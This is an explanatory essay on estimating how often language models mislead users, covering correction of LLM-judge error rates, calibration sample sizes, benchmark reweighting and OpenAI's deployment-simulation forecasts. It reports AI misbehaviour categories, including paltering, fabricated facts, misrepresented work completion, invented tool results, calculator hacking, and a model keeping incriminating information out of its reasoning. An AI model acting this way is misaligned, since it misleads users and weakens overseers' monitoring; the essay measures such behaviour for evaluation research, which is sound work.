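The judge model labels 85% of the outputs correctly in each source. In the debates, its misses and false flags nearly cancel out, so the observed rate is only three percentage points too low. In the log, almost no outputs contain misleading rhetoric, but the judge can wrongly flag any of the thousands that don't, so the observed rate is about 60 times too high.

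### The correction formula

The observed rate is the sum of the real flags and the false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

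true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the log above, it gives (15.175% − 15%) / 70% = 0.25%.

The formula gives an exact result here because the example supplies the exact sensitivity and specificity. A better judge model, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, would produce an observed rate of 1.22% at the same true rate of 0.25% (again invented), and only 18% of its flags would be correct. The table shows the estimates researchers would get if they corrected the 1.22% using slightly wrong error rates.

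| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% (both right) | 0.25% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.28% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 0.47% |
| 90% | 98.5% | −0.31% |

An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity barely changes the corrected estimate, while an error of 0.2 points in the specificity nearly doubles it. A negative estimate means that the judge model raised fewer flags in total than the number of false flags expected at the assumed specificity.

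*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, sets negative corrected rates to zero. GPT-5.4, which was used to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2% (specificity 96.8%). Any observed rate below 3.2% therefore becomes zero, which means only that the rate was too low for the method to detect. Because the sample had only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That may be precise enough for common kinds of pairs, but it would be too imprecise to measure a behaviour that occurs in 0.25% of turns.

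A low observed rate limits the number of false flags but does not show how many flags are real, as with Sharma and colleagues' detections on Claude.ai. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. If the remaining 0.0466% is the uncorrected rate at which an automated grader flagged outputs, the grader's specificity on this traffic must be at least 99.95%, but every flag could still be false.

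A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is also of little use for this correction unless we know what share of the test set was deceptive. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. In an internal test, it had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. If 2% of the test responses were deceptive, those figures imply a specificity of 99.6% and a corrected rate of 2.0%. If 5% were deceptive, the corrected rate falls to 1.3%, and if 10% were, false flags alone could account for the whole 2.1%.

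### Uncertainty about the judge

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the judge model have labelled. A small calibration set makes the corrected rate uncertain, however many turns the judge model has labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Their formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

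variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n turns, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ non-cases and m₁ cases. The three terms in square brackets come from the sample of turns, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity.

Before calculating the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong label to the judge model's record on cases, and the same to its record on non-cases. They also add about two flagged and two unflagged turns to the main sample. Without these additions, a judge model that made no mistakes on a small calibration set would have an estimated error rate of zero with no uncertainty. The interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. They then shift its centre slightly and cut off anything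 below 0% or above 100%.

At a low base rate, θ² is tiny, so the sensitivity term is close to zero. The table shows the results of applying their method to the invented judge model above, with 100,000 turns from the log and 100 cases in the calibration set.

| Non-cases in the calibration set | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% to 0.87% |
| 5,000 | 0% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 0.48% |
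| 20,000 | 0.08% to 0.43% |
| Sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 0.17% to 0.33% |

With 1,000 non-cases, about 99% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so running the judge model on millions more turns would barely narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues also suggest how to divide a fixed number of human labels between cases and non-cases. They start with a small pilot, for example ten of each, and then use an approximation that works best when the judge model is nearly perfect. In this example the approximation gives about 26 non-cases for every case, because it treats the observed rate of 1.22% as close to the true rate. With the true rate of 0.25%, their variance formula gives an optimal ratio of about 130 to one. A pilot with ten non-cases is also too small to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 95%.

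### When human labels are enough

A study that can afford 10,000 human labels may not need the formula, because people can label that many random turns from the log and the researchers can count the misleading ones. The table compares this with three ways of adding unlimited labels from the same invented judge model.

| Method | Standard error (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Count the human labels | 0.050 points |
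| Correction formula | 0.113 points |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | 0.101 points |
| PPI++ | 0.046 points |

PPI starts with the judge model's observed rate and subtracts the average amount by which its labels exceed the human ones. PPI++ starts with the human rate and adjusts it using the judge model's labels, weighted by how informative they are. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples. They also showed that PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient estimator they derived. At this base rate, though, even PPI++ with the best weight is only slightly more precise than using the human labels alone, because most of the judge model's flags are false. If the judge model's specificity were 99.9%, the standard error of PPI++ would fall to 0.031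 points.

By Lee and colleagues' criterion, the correction formula improves on human labels in this example only if the specificity exceeds about 99.8%. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

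The correction formula remains valid when the calibration set contains a much larger share of misleading responses than the log, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is an advantage over PPI and PPI++, which need the human-labelled turns to be a random sample of the log.

### Choosing a judge model

Researchers often pick the judge model that agrees most with human labels. When the behaviour is rare, this can select a poor judge, since a model that never flags anything would be right 99.75% of the time in the invented log. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity instead. A model that never flags anything scores only 50% on this measure, whatever the base rate.

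Their main argument concerns comparisons between models. If the judge model's error rates are the same for two models, false flags raise both observed rates, and

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The term in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also preserves the largest share of any true difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of five models, the judge that ranked the models best, out of three, had the highest balanced accuracy 75.2% of the time and the highest ordinary accuracy 67.5% of the time.

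The best judge for ranking models can be a poor one for measuring a rare behaviour. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, judge A has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, while judge B has 20% and 100%. Balanced accuracy favours A, by 61% to 60%. At a true rate of 0.25%, A would flag 2.56% of items, and only about one flag in 40 would be correct. B would flag 0.05%, all correctly, and dividing that figure by B's 20% sensitivity would recover the true rate. But B's perfect specificity is an estimate from only 800 non-cases, and by the rule of three its false-flag rate could be as high as 0.37%.

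Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model with higher balanced accuracy can still produce more false positives, and they advise checking both error rates. When the base rate is well below 1%, specificity should take priority, as long as the judge catches a reasonable share of the cases.

### What raises false flags in ordinary use

Specificity depends on the non-cases that the judge model meets. In debates, these are mostly arguments for correct answers. A usage log contains many kinds of text that look misleading out of context:

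- **Fiction.** A user asks for a scene in which a swindler sells a fake cure. The sales pitch deceives a character, not the user.
- **Requested persuasion.** A speech for a school debate leaves out the other side's evidence because the user asked for one side.
- **Honest hedging.** Accurate qualifiers can look like weasel words.
- **Translation.** A faithful translation of a misleading advertisement repeats its claims.

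The last kind resembles a problem in one of OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-5.5. The company traced a low score for hateful content to requests to translate disallowed text, and such requests don't violate its policies.

To take invented numbers, suppose fiction and requested persuasion make up 10% of a log, and the judge model wrongly flags 10% of those turns and 0.2% of the others. Its false-flag rate is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 1.18%. If such requests fall to 5% of the log over the summer holidays, the false-flag rate drops to 0.69%. Researchers who still corrected with 1.18% would get a negative estimate whenever the true rate was below about 0.5%. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for different groups of responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results.

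A judge's error rates can depend as much on which model wrote the responses as on their subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to biology questions. Youden's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models with one set of error rates made Gemma look 33 points less accurate (95% interval −49 to −19 points). Without correction, Gemma looked 12.7 points less accurate. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when those values look poor.

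### Which rates in *Machine Bullshit* survive

Liang and colleagues tested their judge model, o3-mini, on responses to 30 scenarios from BullshitEval. For each tactic, ten people judged whether each response contained it, and the majority view became the reference label. The table shows how often the judge model matched this label, along with two measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the judge model with the majority, and Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters with one another. Both are 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper doesn't report the values in the last column, but because there were only 30 responses, the published accuracy and kappa limit them to a few possibilities.

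| Tactic | Accuracy | Kappa | Alpha among raters | Possible specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 90% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 79% to 100% |
| Empty rhetoric | 70% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 56% to 86% |
| Paltering | 70% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 57% to 81% |
| Weasel words | 83.3% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 20% or 50% |

The low alphas mean the raters often disagreed about what to count. The raters saw only the user's question and the response, so they may have missed paltering that hid a defect mentioned only in the assistant's instructions.

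The judge model always matched the majority where at least 80% of raters agreed, but the paper doesn't report how many responses that covers. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge model's reasoning, and the majority agreed with it every time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

These figures rule out using the judge model unchanged on a usage log. Its specificity for paltering was at most 81% on BullshitEval, so with the same specificity it would label at least 19% of the log's responses as paltering even if none were. But the same judge found 0% paltering in Llama-3.3-70b's responses to plain political opinion prompts. Its specificity must have been far higher there, so the BullshitEval validation can't be used to correct the political rates.

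The correction is least reliable for GPT-4o-mini's 91% rate of weasel words. If the specificity was 20%, the accuracy and kappa imply a sensitivity of 96%, and the corrected rate is 69%. If the specificity was 50%, they imply a sensitivity of 86%, and the corrected rate is above 100%. The first specificity rests on five non-cases and the second on two, and with an alpha of 0.03 it is unclear what the true labels would be.

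The evidence supports an increase in paltering in the simulated shop after RLHF, but not a precise estimate of its size. If the judge model's error rates stayed the same, false flags can't explain a rise of 57.8 points. But dividing that rise by J, which was about 0.4 on BullshitEval, would give an impossible 144 points. The judge model must therefore have worked better in the shop, or its error rates must have changed with the tested model's style.

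The rate of unfounded claims about products holds up best, because the judge model only had to label whether the assistant had claimed a feature, and the product list supplied the truth. The human studies didn't check these labels. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both only 90%, though, the corrected rate when the list had no entry for the feature would have risen from 14% to 93%, compared with the published rise from 20.9% to 84.5%.

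### How many non-cases to check

For a rate below 1%, researchers can work out the necessary number of verified non-cases from the variance formula. To keep the margin of error from specificity alone within about half the rate, they need roughly

non-cases = 16 × false-flag rate ÷ (rate × J)²

If the judge model flags none of the non-cases, the formula gives zero, which is too few. The rule of three then gives a minimum of 6 ÷ observed rate, at which false flags probably make up no more than half of what the judge model reports. It is safer to use the larger of the two numbers, which the table shows for a judge model with 90% sensitivity.

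| Rate to report | No false flags found | False-flag rate of 0.1% | False-flag rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 700 | 2,000 |
| 0.25% | 2,700 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,700 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The non-cases should come from random turns in the same log, ideally one per user. The human labels also have to be very accurate, because wrongly marking one ordinary response in 200 as misleading would produce a rate of 0.5% from errors alone, twice the rate in the example. When the two people labelling a turn disagree, a third person with access to the relevant facts should decide.

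When researchers have permission to read flagged turns, checking the flags takes much less work and removes the need to estimate specificity. In the example with a 1.22% observed rate, checkers would find that about 92 of 500 randomly chosen flags were correct. Correctly flagged turns would then make up 0.225% of all turns, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated true rate of 0.25%. This estimate depends more on the sensitivity than before. If the sensitivity were really 60%, the true rate would be 0.37%. Researchers can check the sensitivity by labelling some unflagged turns as well, as in two-stage sampling.

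Checking flags can't correct the estimated rate when a judge model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored automated transaction agents and caught only about 20% of the known patterns of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the correction formula had no flags to use. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. The 20% also can't serve as the formula's sensitivity, which is the share of misleading turns caught, because it is the share of failure patterns caught.

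## Carrying a rate from one source to another, and checking it

Even with perfect labels, a rate describes only the outputs it came from. Outside researchers who can't read a company's usage log may still know roughly what it contains, because some companies publish totals by subject. They can then try to adjust a benchmark's rate to ordinary use by reweighting. They measure the rate for each kind of request in the benchmark, then average these rates according to how often each kind occurs in use:

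estimated base rate = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of real use × rate in the benchmark)

Epidemiologists do much the same when they compare death rates in countries with different mixes of ages. The table shows an invented benchmark.

| Kind of request | Share of the benchmark | Rate in the benchmark | Share of real use | Contribution to the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points |
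| Politics | 20% | 50% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| Coding | 10% | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| Everything else | 0% | unknown | 48% | 0 to 48 points |

The benchmark's rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 1%, or 24.1%. In real use, the same three kinds of request contribute only 3.4 percentage points to the base rate. The benchmark doesn't cover the other 48% of turns, so the base rate could be anywhere from 3.4%, if none of those turns are misleading, to 51.4%, if all of them are.

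### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting gives a single correct figure only under two assumptions:

- Within each kind of request, the behaviour is equally likely in both sources.
- Every kind of request that people make also appears in the benchmark.

The invented benchmark covers only 52% of real turns. Dividing the 3.4 points by 52% gives an estimate of 6.5% for all turns, but only if responses to requests for letters, recipes and medical answers, which the benchmark leaves out, are misleading as often as responses to the requests it covers.

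Labelling some of the uncovered turns works much better. If researchers labelled 1,000 random turns from the uncovered 48% and found 10 misleading ones, the exact binomial interval for that group would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The base rate would then lie between about 3.6% and 4.3%, if we ignore the uncertainty in the other three rates.

Differences in how often the behaviour occurs within a kind of request are harder to notice. Suppose half of the benchmark's shopping questions ask about a feature that the product list doesn't mention. The model misleads on 38% of these and 2% of the others, which averages 20%. If only a tenth of real shopping questions are about an unlisted feature, the real rate for shopping is 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.6%. The three kinds of request then contribute only about 2.0 points, so 3.4% was not a true minimum.

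Dividing shopping into these two groups would fix the problem, but only if researchers know how common each group is in real use. Finer divisions also leave fewer benchmark questions in each group, and some groups may have none.

Reweighting can also magnify random error. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, only 100 are about coding, and a 1% rate among those is one misleading response. The exact confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Because coding makes up 40% of real use, it could contribute anywhere from almost nothing to 2.2 percentage points to the reweighted rate.

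### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids dividing requests into kinds, because the new model responds to a random sample of real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment that imitates the product.
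3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix the judge model's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the cases. The resulting rate is their forecast.
5. After release, the same judge model labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method simulates only one response per conversation. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

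Their main test, which OpenAI published in June 2026, used GPT-5.2 conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's rates in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and the rest cover behaviours such as concealing uncertainty. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, bringing the total to about 1.3 million conversations.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind to the outcomes, although people were already using the model when the team finished them.

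Deployment simulation still needs assumptions like those behind reweighting. People must send the new model roughly the same mix of requests as they sent the old one, and the new model must behave in the simulation as it does in the product. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, which is some evidence that the simulation looks realistic to a model.

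### Predicting increases and decreases

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, saved prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one, the benchmark predicts that it will misbehave more often in use. OpenAI has such prompts only for disallowed content, so the comparison covers nine categories across three model changes, or 27 cases.

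| Cases counted | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
| 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 | 7 |
| The 4 of those 13 that come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts | 4 | 2 |
| The 13 without 3 ties on extremism (calculated) | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The 12-to-7 result is the strongest published evidence that replayed conversations predict changes better than prompts chosen for past failures. But much of the gap comes from extremism. The models never failed on the Challenging Prompts for extremism, so that benchmark predicted no change three times and was wrong each time. The simulation was right all three times, but its estimates were based on very few cases. Its rates of 0.8 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4 correspond to one case and two cases in about 200,000 simulated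 conversations per model.

The simulation still does better in the other ten cases, but not by enough to rule out chance. None of the 27 cases involves misleading rhetoric, because OpenAI has no Challenging Prompts for the categories closest to it.

The researchers also used Challenging Prompts to forecast rates. For each category, they plotted three earlier models' benchmark failure rates against their rates in ChatGPT on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. They then read off the rate that matched GPT-5.4's benchmark score. With only three points for each line, one unusual model can change the forecast a lot. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, about 16 times too low. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, which was almost exactly right. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories.

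### Assuming that nothing changes

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but the final analysis didn't support that hypothesis (p = 0.66).

To score a forecast, they calculated how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were right. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores across the 20 categories, then recalculated that average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well against the old rate as it had with the actual signs.

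The table shows how far each forecast was from GPT-5.4's measured rate in the four categories closest to misleading rhetoric and in calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser as a calculator. The last two columns are calculated from rates that Williams and colleagues report.

| Category | Simulation's forecast, per 100,000 turns | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
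| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 2.5 times too low | 1.2 times too low |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 1.4 times too high | almost none |
| Misrepresented work completion | 281.2 | 1.1 times too high | almost none |
| Invented or misstated tool results | 198.2 | almost none | 3.2 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 21 times too low | 3.2 times too low |

Assuming no change was therefore more accurate than the simulation in three of the four categories that matter most here. In the fourth, the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise that assuming no change would have missed. A developer might accept several modest errors to get that warning. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's, and it actually rose by a fifth.

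These categories also determined the overall test result. The simulation's gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and the miss on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remainder.

Williams and colleagues report that the simulation's estimate was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They argue that large changes matter most when a company decides whether to release a model, which is reasonable. But the error from assuming no change is the size of the change, so selecting the categories that changed most selects those where the old rate is least accurate. A company can't make that selection before release, because nobody yet knows which categories will change most.

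The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three forecast models. Because the categories range from a few cases per 100,000 to several hundred, any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories alone, the correlation works out at 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

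### Changed prompts and an unrealistic environment

A forecast can miss because people send the new model different prompts or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. This gave them three rates for each category: the forecast from old prompts, the simulated rate on new prompts, and the actual rate. The total error is then a product:

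forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ simulated on new prompts) × (simulated on new prompts ÷ actual)

In the first bracket, the model and the test environment are the same, so any difference comes from the prompts. In the second, the model and the source of the prompts are the same, so any difference comes from the environment.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecast is 30 cases per 100,000, the simulated rate on new prompts is 20, and the actual rate is 40. The change in prompts makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.5, and the simulated environment makes it too low by a factor of 2. The forecast ends up too low by a factor of only 1.33, which understates the error from the simulation.

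The environment caused most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 study, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the simulated responses differed from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this.

This is fairly encouraging, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, so users had little reason to change their habits. A new shopping feature could create thousands of conversations unlike any in the old log, and rerunning old conversations can't show how a model would handle them. The researchers warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

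Some tools are hard to imitate even with the right software. If the new model searches for something the old model never looked up, the simulation has no recorded result to return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original conversation, the code as it then stood, past tool results and read-only network services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

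Realistic-looking continuations can still show misbehaviour at the wrong rate, so OpenAI also compared the simulated and real rates. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the two rates for GPT-5.4 were "just about" within the error bars. However, employees' coding tasks differ from most ChatGPT conversations and offer fewer occasions for persuasive wording.

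### Corrections after the outcomes were known

After looking at the real rates, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison. The table shows the results at each stage.

| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat the old rate | Categories where simulation beat Challenging Prompts |
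|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before the researchers saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The final advantage over Challenging Prompts is barely significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as a confirmed prediction because they changed the calculation after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they finished before release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

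To their credit, the researchers published all three stages and made corrections that weakened their own result. But OpenAI designed the method, ran the simulation, supplied the real conversations, chose the judge model and decided how to score the forecasts. Outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the labels or the sampling.

Using the same judge model before and after release can also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge catches 90% of misleading responses and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. If 0.05% of responses are misleading in the simulation and 0.10% are after release, the forecast is off by a factor of two. But the judge would flag 0.245% of responses before release and 0.290% after, so the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of only 1.2, because most of the flags are false both times. A fair test of the method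 for misleading rhetoric would need humans to check the labels from both before and after release.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but published checks of the later forecasts are scarce. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the simulation experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation too much to compare them with new measurements. A developer that expects to improve its simulation could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old version until the check is complete.

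The same card reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. This figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its actual rates, so it measures how realistic the simulated environment is. It doesn't include errors from changes in what people ask, and it isn't comparable with the 1.5 for complete forecasts.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI simulated both the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations and reported the difference. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out. The comparison predicted that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if noise alone had less than a 10% chance of producing a difference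 that large, and did not adjust for testing several categories. If it tested ten categories and none had really changed, it would typically still find one significant change.

The same idea can give a rate as well as a direction:

adjusted forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's actual rate was 56.0, and scaling GPT-5.4's simulated rate by the ratio of 56.0 to 37.6 gives an adjusted forecast of 54.4. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 63.4, much closer to the adjusted forecast than to the unadjusted one. Across the nine disallowed-content categories that Williams and colleagues list in full, the geometric mean error is a factor of about 1.4 for adjusted forecasts, 1.5 for unadjusted forecasts and 1.6 when GPT-5.2's actual rates are used as the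 forecast. These differences are small, cover only nine categories and were calculated after the outcomes were known, so researchers would need to test the adjustment on another model before relying on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result compares two models on the company's own work and is not a forecast of a rate in ChatGPT.

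The card also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If doubts stop appearing in a model's reasoning, the measured rates of concealed uncertainty before and after release will both be too low. A forecast could then look accurate even though the judge model misses many cases.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the forecasts. A full replication needs a company's conversations from before and after a release, so only another developer or an outside team with access to private logs could do one.

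### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can use WildChat's public conversations to estimate rates in ChatGPT, though less accurately than OpenAI can with its own data. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates in those responses with the rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations on recent ChatGPT conversations. Within a category, the WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

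The predictions were somewhat less accurate when the judge model couldn't read the models' reasoning. For the misalignment categories, which include the four closest to misleading rhetoric, they were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.115).

Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors for what looks like the same test, 3.6 times with the reasoning and 4.0 times without it. They explain in a footnote that they included more models. Their analysis adds OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5 to the paper's three. If these figures are simple averages over models, the two added models must have averaged an error of about 5.3 times. The post's list of categories also differs slightly from the paper's, which may explain some of the gap. An outside researcher deciding how far to trust WildChat for a new model should probably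 use the larger errors, because nobody knows in advance whether the next model will resemble GPT-5.4 or o3.

The predictions also varied widely in accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. If WildChat gave a rate of 0.25% for some behaviour, the rate in ChatGPT could be as low as 0.02% or as high as 2.7%.

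Predictions were worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic tasks, which include all four of the categories closest to misleading rhetoric. They report that errors in these six were about 37 times those in the other categories, but don't say how they calculated this. The figure doesn't fit with the average error of 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories. Six of those eight are the agentic ones, and no error can be less than 1, so the simple average for the six could be at most about 4.5. The two figures must come from different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may dominate one of them. Predictions from WildChat are clearly worse for these categories, but these figures don't establish how much worse.

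If a company publishes its current mix of subjects, outsiders could reweight WildChat to match it and improve on a plain random sample. But reweighting could not make up for WildChat's shortage of long tasks that use tools.

WildChat may also predict OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its users were talking to OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility, and nobody can settle it until other companies compare WildChat with their own logs.

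### Agreement about which model is worse

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a model invents long conversations to tempt another model into serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving its user or undermining human oversight. For WildChat, 15 models from four companies responded to 10,000 prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of behaviours to look for.

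Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. These eleven ranked in almost the same order in both sources, with a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only two of the 55 pairs of models were in a different order.

The comparison has some weak points. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and worked out the names of unlabelled models from their release dates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and some of the models it assessed were OpenAI's. Replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, barely changed the order of the models.

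Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. WildChat may pick up a general tendency to behave well that also shows in Petri's more extreme situations, in which case ordinary conversations would help predict rare and dangerous behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as making up facts, handling uncertainty badly or complying too readily. The two sources would then agree because they measure much the same thing, and their agreement would be little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is correct.

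Release dates may also contribute to this agreement. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the two sources will agree on much of the order even if they measure unrelated behaviours. Comparing models released at about the same time would help check this. The 63.9% result for pairs of GPT-5 models suggests that it is much harder to use WildChat to rank similar models on a single behaviour than to rank models from different years and companies on their overall conduct.

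Whatever the explanation, a correlation between ranks can't show how often anything happens, because it uses only the order of the scores. Here are three invented models with perfect agreement between an audit and a usage log:

| Model | Misleading responses in the audit | Misleading responses in the usage log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.02% | 1,500 |
| B | 50% | 0.03% | about 1,670 |
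| C | 90% | 0.60% | 150 |

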